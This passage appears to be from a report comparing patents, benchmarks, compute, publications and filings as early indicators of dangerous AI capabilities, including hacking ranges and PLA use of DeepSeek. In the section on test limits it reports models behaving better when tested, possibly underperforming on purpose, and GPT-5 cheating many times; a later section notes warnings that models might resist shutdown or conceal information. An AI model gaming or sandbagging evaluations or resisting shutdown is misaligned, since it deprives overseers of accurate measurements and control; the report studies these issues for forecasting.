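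US language patents gave an even more misleading picture. Fang and colleagues found that the number granted per year rose for two decades, reached 7,930 in 2020, and then declined moderately, while the number in China rose sharply after 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the US decline, and Fang and colleagues consider the United States clearly ahead in language technology, but the patent counts alone would have suggested that it was losing momentum. US patenting as a whole fell over the same period, which probably explains some of the decline.

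Changes in vocabulary can also make patent counts understate a technique's importance. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one piece at a time based on what came before. Yet WIPO counted only 557 patent families on autoregressive models in 2025, probably because applicants now prefer the term "large language model". Patents on speech and music fell in 2024, while companies were releasing better voice assistants and music generators. WIPO suggests that many of these products now run on general-purpose models, so their patents end up in other categories.

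For techniques, patents followed capability. They eventually recorded the shift to language models very clearly, but too late to help anyone predict it.

### Coding, agents and biology

Some of WIPO's other categories are closer to dangerous capabilities. Patent families on generating software or code rose from 339 in 2023 to 1,616 in 2025, faster than generative AI patent families as a whole. The best result on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, also rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

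Here patents and capability at least moved in the same direction. But because of the publication delay, most of these patents became public only when the test scores were already rising. The patents are evidence that companies were investing in coding, but a forecaster could have learned this earlier from AI coding assistants, which had been on sale since 2022.

Agents matter more for autonomous hacking, because an attacker has to carry out many steps in a row. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Worldwide patent applications on agents also rose by at least 59% over two years, according to IFI CLAIMS.

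The ranking of companies shows the mismatch between patents and capability more clearly than the growth rate does. Nvidia filed the most applications on agents in 2025, with 225 worldwide, followed by Google with 222 and Microsoft with 217. Anthropic filed eight applications on all subjects, yet its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model scored 61.4% on the OSWorld benchmark in September 2025, close to the best result. An analyst who used the patent ranking to decide whose agents to test first would have started with Nvidia and probably never reached Anthropic.

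In biology, the patent count fell in 2024 while the science advanced. WIPO counted 523 patent families on generating molecules, genes or proteins in 2023, 397 in 2024 and 766 in 2025. In 2024, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, and two of the company's researchers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The families published that year mostly date from 2022 and early 2023, so the fall may reflect fewer filings before these events. The numbers are also small enough for a few companies' decisions to change the trend.

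Biology has no single benchmark comparable to SWE-bench, so it is hard to say how far the patents lagged behind. The category also poorly matches one of the main worries about biological weapons, that a chatbot could guide someone through laboratory work they could not do alone. Such a chatbot produces text, so a patent on it would probably be among the nearly 11,800 families that WIPO counted under text in 2025.

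## Benchmarks, compute and publications as alternative indicators

Instead of searching patents, a forecaster can test existing models, track how much computing power developers are assembling, or read published research. None of these methods combines good coverage, specificity, lead time and resistance to manipulation, but their weaknesses differ from those of patents.

### How METR measures time horizons

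A score of 76% on a hacking exercise means little unless the reader knows how hard the exercise was. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon to make scores easier to interpret by expressing difficulty as how long tasks take humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the times from its own quality checks.

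An AI agent then attempts every task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, a 50% chance for a four-hour task and a 20% chance for a 16-hour task.

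Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a four-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours. The model's chance of success also varies between four-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

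In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set of harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and the 3.6-month doubling time comes from the same results. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

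A steady trend gives a forecaster some lead time. If the best model can complete 27-hour tasks and that length keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will be able to complete tasks of one working month (about 167 hours) nine or ten months from now. If the length doubled every seven months, reaching that point would take about a year and a half.

In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. November's figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. METR had changed the tasks by then, so this doesn't prove the January forecast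 right, but it suggests that one surprising measurement is a poor reason to abandon a trend.

Outside statisticians have checked the measure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift a predicted date by about four months, which is tolerable for many purposes.

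Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this problem affects the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part.

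### Breaking into simulated networks

METR's tasks mix hacking with ordinary programming. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures hacking more directly. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model try to break into them without human help.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how two OpenAI models did that December on Zero Energy, a much harder range. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

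| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

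AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. The network had no active defenders, whereas a real company might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, a forecaster would learn far more about hacking from this table than from any count of security patents.

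On its own, Zero Energy would have been a poor early warning. One model failed every attempt and a later one succeeded every time, so the results would have shown no progress until a model could already complete the range. The easier range gave better warning, because once a model had beaten a weak network in April, it was reasonable to expect that others would beat stronger ones.

Publication timing also matters. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it about a week later with the Critical rating. The government therefore had a few days' notice before the release, but everyone else had to rely on OpenAI's own rating until AISI published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

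### Where tests fall short

Benchmarks quickly become too easy for the best models. METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but its *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of it. With few hard tasks left, the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also became more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

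Harder tests take a lot of work to build. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled labour. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and models beat it on their first attempt. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics, science and coding, where models have come close to the maximum score within months on tests meant to last for years.

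A model's behaviour during a test may also be unrepresentative. METR says AI systems typically recognise when someone is testing them and behave better as a result, and that capable models might also hold back on tests of ability. METR used another AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also caught it cheating many times. Evaluators have to look for both cheating, which raises scores, and deliberate underperformance, which lowers them.

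Independent testers also depend on the labs. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that they depended on redacted material, but readers cannot check those conclusions.

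Public test results also have gaps. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so its chart omits any stronger model that a lab is using internally. METR also does not test every release. Its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

The most serious objection is that tests overstate what models can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons from tests with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the tests implied time horizons 33 times longer than those on OpenAI's real work and 41 times longer than those on Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, performance on real work would lag about 18 months behind performance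 on the tests. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the lag longer.

Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Staff may also have given the models some impossible tasks. But METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that agents did worse on messier ones.

This objection probably matters less for hacking than for research. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models by trial and error. Hacking suits this kind of training because an attacker can often tell right away whether a break-in has worked. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may have to wait days to learn whether an experiment has failed. A good score on written biology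 questions is also weaker evidence of practical ability.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Developers rarely report it now, but outsiders can estimate it. One method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

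For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days if they ran at 40% of that speed.

Another method starts from the model itself. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a standard language model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to learn from the result:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

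OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The hypothetical 20,000-chip run above would take more than 200 times as many.

Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI uses both methods. When neither is possible, Epoch AI may estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is reasonable for filling a gap in a database, but the estimate gives a forecaster no information beyond the benchmark scores. Epoch AI is most likely to need such estimates for the secretive labs that forecasters most want to know about.

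The main advantage of compute as an indicator is that much of it becomes visible before the model exists. A developer has to obtain chips, put them in a data centre and supply it with power, and each step leaves traces such as sales figures and building permits. Training comes afterwards, and some runs have lasted more than 100 days. An analyst who sees a very large cluster under construction therefore has months of warning that someone will be able to train a larger model.

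Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The power capacity of AI data centres grew about 2.7-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2025, from 10.3 to 27.3 gigawatts. These figures cover all installed chips, including those used to serve customers, so they don't show how fast the compute used to train individual models is growing.

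Capacity that grows 3.3-fold a year doubles roughly every seven months, while METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. A forecaster who assumed that the length of tasks models can handle doubles whenever capacity does would have expected about half the actual pace.

Better methods explain part of the difference. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from a non-profit institute, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection of training data. Developers can also improve a system without retraining it. Benaich describes a controlled study in which better tools, context and feedback raised a model's success rate on 100 programming tasks from 52.5% to 65.5%, an improvement that an analyst tracking compute would have missed.

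Compute also doesn't indicate which capabilities a model will have. The same cluster can train a model that writes contracts or one that breaks into networks, and usually the model will be able to do some of both. The capacity estimates come from company revenues, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, so they cover a company like Nvidia better than a military programme that buys chips quietly. They also don't show how an owner divides its chips between training and serving customers. Model size, the amount of training data and the length of training would help outsiders estimate the missing information, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing these details for several of their largest models.

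A large data centre would be hard to fake or to hide for long. Developers could announce one that they never finish, but chip deliveries and power connections would reveal this.

### What researchers still publish

For most of the 2010s, reading papers was the best way to follow AI. Researchers published within weeks or months of getting a result and described both the method and how well it worked. Google's transformer paper, for example, came out well before the patent application did. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included the numbers of parameters and training tokens used in the compute calculation above. It also showed that performance kept improving as models got larger, which strongly suggested that developers would build larger ones.

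OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test scores but not the model's size or the amount of its training data. Other leading labs have also begun to disclose less. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code and made the code fully open for only four.

Citations show the change as well. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only 6 of those of 2024. Since companies build nearly all notable models, the organisations behind the most capable systems now write few of the papers that other researchers rely on most. (Companies may still publish a lot of work that attracts fewer citations, and the ranking for 2024 could change as its papers get older.)

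Papers are still useful for tracking developers who publish. China's share of the 100 most-cited papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, and DeepSeek has explained its models in far more detail in papers than in its one known patent application. University groups also publish on hacking agents and protein design, and a paper that reports a success rate is more specific than a patent claim without one. But an outside group's results only set a minimum for what is possible, because a frontier lab may have better results that it has not published.

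Authors choose what to report, and they can leave out failed experiments or compare their system with weak competitors. Other researchers can sometimes expose this by repeating the work, but only if the paper contains enough detail. A lab that wants to hide a method can choose not to publish it, and it gives up even less by doing so than by not filing a patent.

### Which indicators forecasters use

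The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, recently changed its forecast because of an assessment METR made inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

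They also extrapolated ECI scores, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs, and how much Anthropic's staff say AI helps them. None of the forecasting methods they list uses patents. The project had earlier called METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

A forecast can depend heavily on access to AI companies. The evidence that most influenced Lifland and colleagues came from METR's visit to a single company, Anthropic, which had redacted most of the details. They had few alternatives, because no public source measures automated AI research nearly as directly.

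Epoch AI uses benchmarks to judge whether progress is accelerating. The data collections featured on its website cover models' capabilities, data centres, chip owners, companies and polling, but not patents. It also builds its own tests, including *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code. METR relies on tests and, where a company allows it, on internal evidence.

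The International AI Safety Report, a review of the field by a large group of experts, uses METR's chart as a key reference, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Lab safety frameworks also centre on tests, because the frameworks' thresholds describe what a model can do. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, AISI could check the rating by letting the model attack a network, whereas a patent search offers no comparable check.

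Forecasters could be wrong to ignore patents. Many forecasters come from machine learning or statistics and have probably never worked with patent data. Their neglect of patents is evidence that patents are not obviously useful to them, but it is not evidence that anyone has tested whether patents improve forecasts.

### Whether patents add anything

Patents could be weak evidence by themselves and still improve a forecast, if they reveal something that the other indicators miss. The likelihood ratio then has to take the other evidence into account:

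LR = P(patents | close to the capability, other evidence) ÷ P(patents | not close, other evidence)

Suppose an analyst knows that a developer's models improved from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise in three months. A surge in the developer's security patents, published 18 months after the first filings, would add almost nothing, because the scores show more recent and more specific progress. If nobody could test the developer's models, the same surge might still be informative.

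A regression could measure this across many developers:

later capability = a + b₁(benchmarks) + b₂(compute) + b₃(publications) + b₄(patents) + error

The analyst could measure later capability as each developer's best score on a hacking test one year after the forecast date. Every variable on the right side of the equation must have been public on the forecast date, so a patent application that was still confidential would not count. The analyst would fit the equation to earlier years and predict later ones, once with patents and once without. If patents add information, b₄ should differ from zero and the predictions should become more accurate. Better predictions are the stricter test, because adding almost any variable makes an equation fit old data slightly better.

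The small number of frontier developers makes statistical testing difficult. Ten developers, observed twice a year for four years, would provide only 80 data points, and these would not be independent because the developers learn from one another. Several have almost no patents, which leaves little variation to study. Patents might also appear to predict capabilities only because larger companies have both more patents and more capable models. Comparing each company with its own past would help with this problem but leave even less data.

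A forecasting contest would avoid some of these problems. The organisers would give every participant the same benchmark results, compute estimates and papers. A randomly chosen third would also receive a summary of recent patents, and another third would receive an equally long summary of unrelated patents, in case extra reading makes people more careful or more confident. Everyone would answer questions with deadlines, such as whether a model from a particular company will solve a given cyber range by June.

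The organisers could use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a model solves the range, a participant who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.49, and one who gave it 40% scores 0.36. Patents add information if the group that saw the relevant patents has a lower average score than the other two groups.

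The contest would need many questions. If relevant patents improve the average score by 0.02, and the difference between groups on a single question typically varies by about 0.1, the organisers would need about 200 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the improvement were only 0.01, they would need nearly 800. A contest could reach 200 questions by including many companies and abilities, but the questions might not all be independent, because a single breakthrough could settle dozens of them at once.

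Patents would most likely add little to forecasts about frontier language models, because the leading labs file few of them and benchmark results come out much sooner. They are more likely to help with slower-moving hardware, such as chips and laboratory equipment. Until someone tests this, forecasters would do best to use compute to judge when a more capable model might arrive and benchmarks to find out what it can do. The table rates each indicator on that basis.

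| Indicator | Coverage of key developers | Specificity to a dangerous capability | Lead time | Resistance to manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and simulated networks | Good for public models, poor for unreleased ones | High if the test targets the ability | Months, if a trend continues; little from a single pass or fail | Moderate: models can cheat or hold back, and labs control access |
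| Training compute | Good for large data centres, poor for individual training runs | Low | Months or more before a model exists | Fairly high: large sites are hard to fake or hide |
| Publications | Poor for leading US labs, better for universities and some Chinese developers | Moderate to high | Often weeks or months after a result, if the authors publish at all | Low: authors choose what to reveal |
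| Patents | Poor for most frontier labs, good for many large technology companies | Low | Usually negative for fast-moving software, possibly years for hardware | Low: companies also file for bargaining, reputation and targets |

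## How security analysts use patents and other official filings

Security analysts often need information that benchmarks don't provide, such as whether a foreign military is trying to build autonomous drones, which universities are helping it, and whose chips the project uses. Patents name people and organisations and describe what they were working on. They rarely show how well a system works, so they are better evidence of intentions than of capability.

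### Intentions, partners and people

The first page of a patent application lists the inventors and the applicants (the people or organisations seeking the patent). If a university and a drone maker apply together, they have probably worked together. Analysts can look up the inventors in papers, staff lists and older patents to find their specialities and past employers. IPWatchdog also suggests reading the background section, where applicants explain what is wrong with existing technology, because it can show which problems they are trying to solve. One reader commented that Japanese companies' patent engineers were doing this kind of analysis well almost 50 years ago.

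Analysts can easily make mistakes when they use patents to trace people and companies. Many Chinese engineers share names such as Wang Wei, so a careless search can combine several people's careers into one. Companies file through subsidiaries, and patents change hands, as when an Adept patent passed to Anthropic. An analyst who finds a link in patents should also look for it in other sources, such as a joint paper or a contract.

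A patent application from a military university shows that some of its researchers were working on a problem, but not that generals asked for the work or will pay for it. The researchers may just have needed a patent to get promoted. To find out what the military itself wants, an analyst needs records of what it tries to buy.

### Chinese military interest in DeepSeek

In October 2025, Reuters published an investigation into how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were using AI. The reporters, Eduardo Baptista and Fanny Potkin, reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The South African site TechCentral reprinted the article.

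| Record | What it showed | What Reuters could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Patent application | Beihang University was using DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions when targeting small, slow aircraft | Whether anyone had built the system |
| Patent applications | 35 mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips | When the Nvidia chips had left the United States |
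| PLA tenders | A dozen indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen | Whether all the products had been built |
| Research summary | Xi'an Technological University reported a DeepSeek system that assesses 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds | Whether the claim was true |
| Press statements | The state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle | How the system works |

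The tenders are the best evidence that the PLA itself was interested in DeepSeek, because a tender comes from a buyer. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, examined several hundred tenders and found that DeepSeek-related tenders became more frequent during 2025. Reuters could not verify all of them. A tender also shows only what a buyer wants. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether anyone had supplied them.

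Patents added details that a tender may leave out, particularly about hardware. The United States banned exports of the A100 chip to China in September 2022. Three years later, Reuters found mentions of the chip in patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and from the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with a history of defence research. The PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed an application in June 2025 on detecting targets in images taken from a distance, and said it had trained its model on A100s. Reporters could read the application by October, well before the usual 18-month wait for publication had ended. Chinese applicants can ask for early publication, so patents from China are sometimes more up to date than the standard timetable suggests.

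The 35 to 15 ratio is harder to interpret. Applicants don't have to name their chips, and a laboratory with smuggled A100s has good reason not to. Beijing has also been pressing Chinese organisations to use domestic technology, which gives applicants a reason to mention Huawei. Both incentives would make Nvidia's share look smaller than it was. Nvidia's spokesperson said that small quantities of old, second-hand products don't "enable anything new", but the count doesn't show how many chips each laboratory had.

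The Xi'an figures show why an analyst should check the arithmetic in a developer's claims. The researchers said that a conventional team of planners would have needed 48 hours for the same 10,000 scenarios, or about 17 seconds per scenario, which is implausibly fast for people weighing up terrain and troop positions. The new system took under five thousandths of a second per scenario, which is too fast for a language model to have reasoned about each one separately, so ordinary simulation software may have done most of the computation.

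*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) describes a letter from the chairman of a US House committee that had obtained documents from Nvidia. According to the letter, the documents showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. An outsider could hardly have learned this from patents, since a supplier's engineers can help a customer without being named as inventors on its patent applications.

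An earlier study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), relied mainly on purchases. They searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. A contract shows that the buyer chose a supplier and agreed to pay, so it is stronger evidence of military demand than a patent or an unanswered tender. But public contracts leave out classified purchases, and a contract doesn't show that the equipment works.

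### Where patents help most and least

Patents should be most useful for physical equipment such as drones, robots, sensors and chips. A rival can buy or capture a drone and take it apart, so its maker has little to gain from keeping the design secret. Patent offices have specific codes for such equipment, and inventors often include measurements, as Meta did for the camera spacing in its headset. The publication delay matters less for equipment that takes years to produce.

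Other evidence can then confirm what the patents suggest. Chinese state media, for example, have released images of armed robot dogs from the manufacturer Unitree in military drills. An analyst who had found patents on robots that scout together could use such images to check whether the army had suitable robots, though a photograph wouldn't show how independently the robots operate.

Patents are probably least useful for forecasting abilities that emerge in general-purpose models, such as hacking or giving advice on biological weapons. Patents are usually strongest as evidence of what a developer intends to build, but a developer may never have intended to create these abilities. For example, a model may become better at hacking only because it has become better at programming.

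The Beihang application falls between these cases. Its inventors built on a language model that DeepSeek had already trained, so the application shows how they planned to use the model but not how good it is. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an analyst could use the application to decide what to test, then give a model a set of simulated encounters with small aircraft and see how well it chooses between them.

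### How far a filing surge should move a forecast

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that an organisation already has a particular capability, then sees a surge in its patent applications on the subject. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method. As before, the analyst multiplies the odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio.

| Filer | Chance of a surge if it has the capability | Chance of a surge if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
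|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | About 12% |
| Specialised research institute | 50% | 10% | 5 | About 36% |

The surge is equally likely in both rows if the organisation has the capability. The forecasts differ because the software company often has surges for other reasons. A ratio near 1.25 is reasonable if the company has filing targets, is building up patents to bargain with, or works in a field where a new model has just set off a wave of filings.

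To justify a ratio of 5, the analyst would need evidence that surges from this filer are rare and hard to explain otherwise. For example, an institute might have filed two or three applications a year for a decade, then twelve in six months, all from one team and on the same narrow problem. The case would be stronger if the institute received no bonuses for patents, similar institutes had no surge, and the applications included results from physical experiments. The analyst should also confirm that the twelve applications belong to twelve patent families, since one invention split into several applications would look like a surge.

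The ratio also depends on the question. The same twelve applications could be five times as likely if the institute is trying to develop a capability as if it isn't, but only 1.25 times as likely if it already has the capability as if it doesn't, because researchers file at many stages of a project. An analyst who uses the higher ratio for the second question treats evidence of intent as equally strong evidence of capability.

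Analysts who combine records also risk counting the same evidence twice. If a patent surge and a new research paper each had a likelihood ratio of 5 and were independent, together they would raise the forecast from 10% to about 74%. But a paper and a patent often describe the same experiment. If the paper adds nothing new, the forecast should stay at about 36%, where the patent surge alone would put it. A tender from a military buyer would usually add more than the paper, because different people wrote it for a different reason.

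### Share registrations

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a registration statement, usually on a form called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over important false statements in it, so it is generally more reliable than a press release. US rules also require companies to describe their patents if the patents are material to the business. Investors can learn from this how much a company thinks it depends on patents, but the company doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets.

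Frontier labs have only recently begun to file registration statements. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft, and published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. That delay of nearly five months is much shorter than the 18 months for a patent, but longer than the current doubling time for METR's time horizons. A company also files a registration statement only when it wants to sell shares. According to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. They showed that nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

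#### Computing commitments

The most useful information for a forecaster is probably how much computing a company has agreed to buy. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at $637 billion. Two days later, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put them at roughly $800 billion. The research firm Sacra gives $895.4 billion, based on an amendment Anthropic filed on 2 November. Sacra's figure includes leases that haven't started and deals signed after September, which probably explains much of the difference. As with patent totals, an analyst has to check what each figure covers before concluding that the commitments have grown.

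The timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the $895.4 billion before 2031 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Only $69.8 billion, or 8%, is due within a year of the end of September, so that figure is the most useful one for a forecast about 2027.

Suppliers' filings can also reveal a developer's plans. In May 2026, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, disclosed in its own S-1 that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which SpaceX also stated that it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre. This is far more specific than a typical patent because it identifies an unreleased model and where it was being trained. By October, Anthropic expected its payments to SpaceX to reach $3.1 billion a month, according to Fried. Either side can cancel with 90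 days' notice, so the later years of the contract are weak evidence of how much computing Anthropic will have.

#### Warnings and plans

Anthropic's warnings to investors attracted more attention than its computing contracts. The company told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). According to Sacra, it also warned that models might resist being shut down or conceal information. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

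The length of these warnings is poor evidence of danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the number of words that technology companies devoted to risk in such filings. Anthropic used the most, with 69,800, and Meta used 15,600. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that few people expect to endanger humanity, came second with 50,400. Companies are harder to sue over risks they have warned investors about, so their lawyers include risks they consider remote. Anthropic would probably have warned about models resisting shutdown whether or not its latest model had done so.

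The company's plans are more informative. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core strategy is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. This is direct evidence that a leading developer intends to automate AI research, one of the dangerous capabilities that forecasters most want to anticipate. It is weaker evidence of how close the company is to doing so. Ambitious plans attract investors, so a company preparing to sell shares has a reason to make such a plan sound achievable. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic also played down the danger, so the filing could both exaggerate the company's progress and understate the risk.

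Fried also pointed to Anthropic's disclosure that an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe that many of these customers were doing distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times and training another model on the answers. If so, some of that revenue came from developers who were catching up by a method that doesn't show up in patents.

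### Building permits and trademarks

Local governments often have to approve a data centre's construction, its connection to the grid and any generators on the site. Their records are among the early signs of new computing power, and Epoch AI combines them with satellite images to track large sites.

But permit applications can come late. xAI began training models at its first Colossus site in Memphis in the summer of 2024, partly on power from gas turbines that local officials treated as temporary. It did not apply for a permit until January 2025, and the application covered 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines from the air. An analyst who relied on the application would have learned about the site's gas power at least five months late and would have counted fewer than half of the turbines.

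Developers can obscure who owns a site. Meta, for example, used a subsidiary called Laidley LLC for its very large data centre in Louisiana. An analyst can still see from the power request that someone is planning an enormous facility.

Trademark applications are easier to find but much less useful. OpenAI applied to register "GPT-5" in the United States on 18 July 2023 and released the model on 7 August 2025, almost 25 months later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5. US law allows such early applications because an applicant needs only a genuine intention to use the name. Anyone who inferred from the application that the model was nearly ready would have been wrong by well over a year. Analysts also learned little from it about OpenAI's plans, since GPT-4 had come out that March and a GPT-5 was already to be expected.

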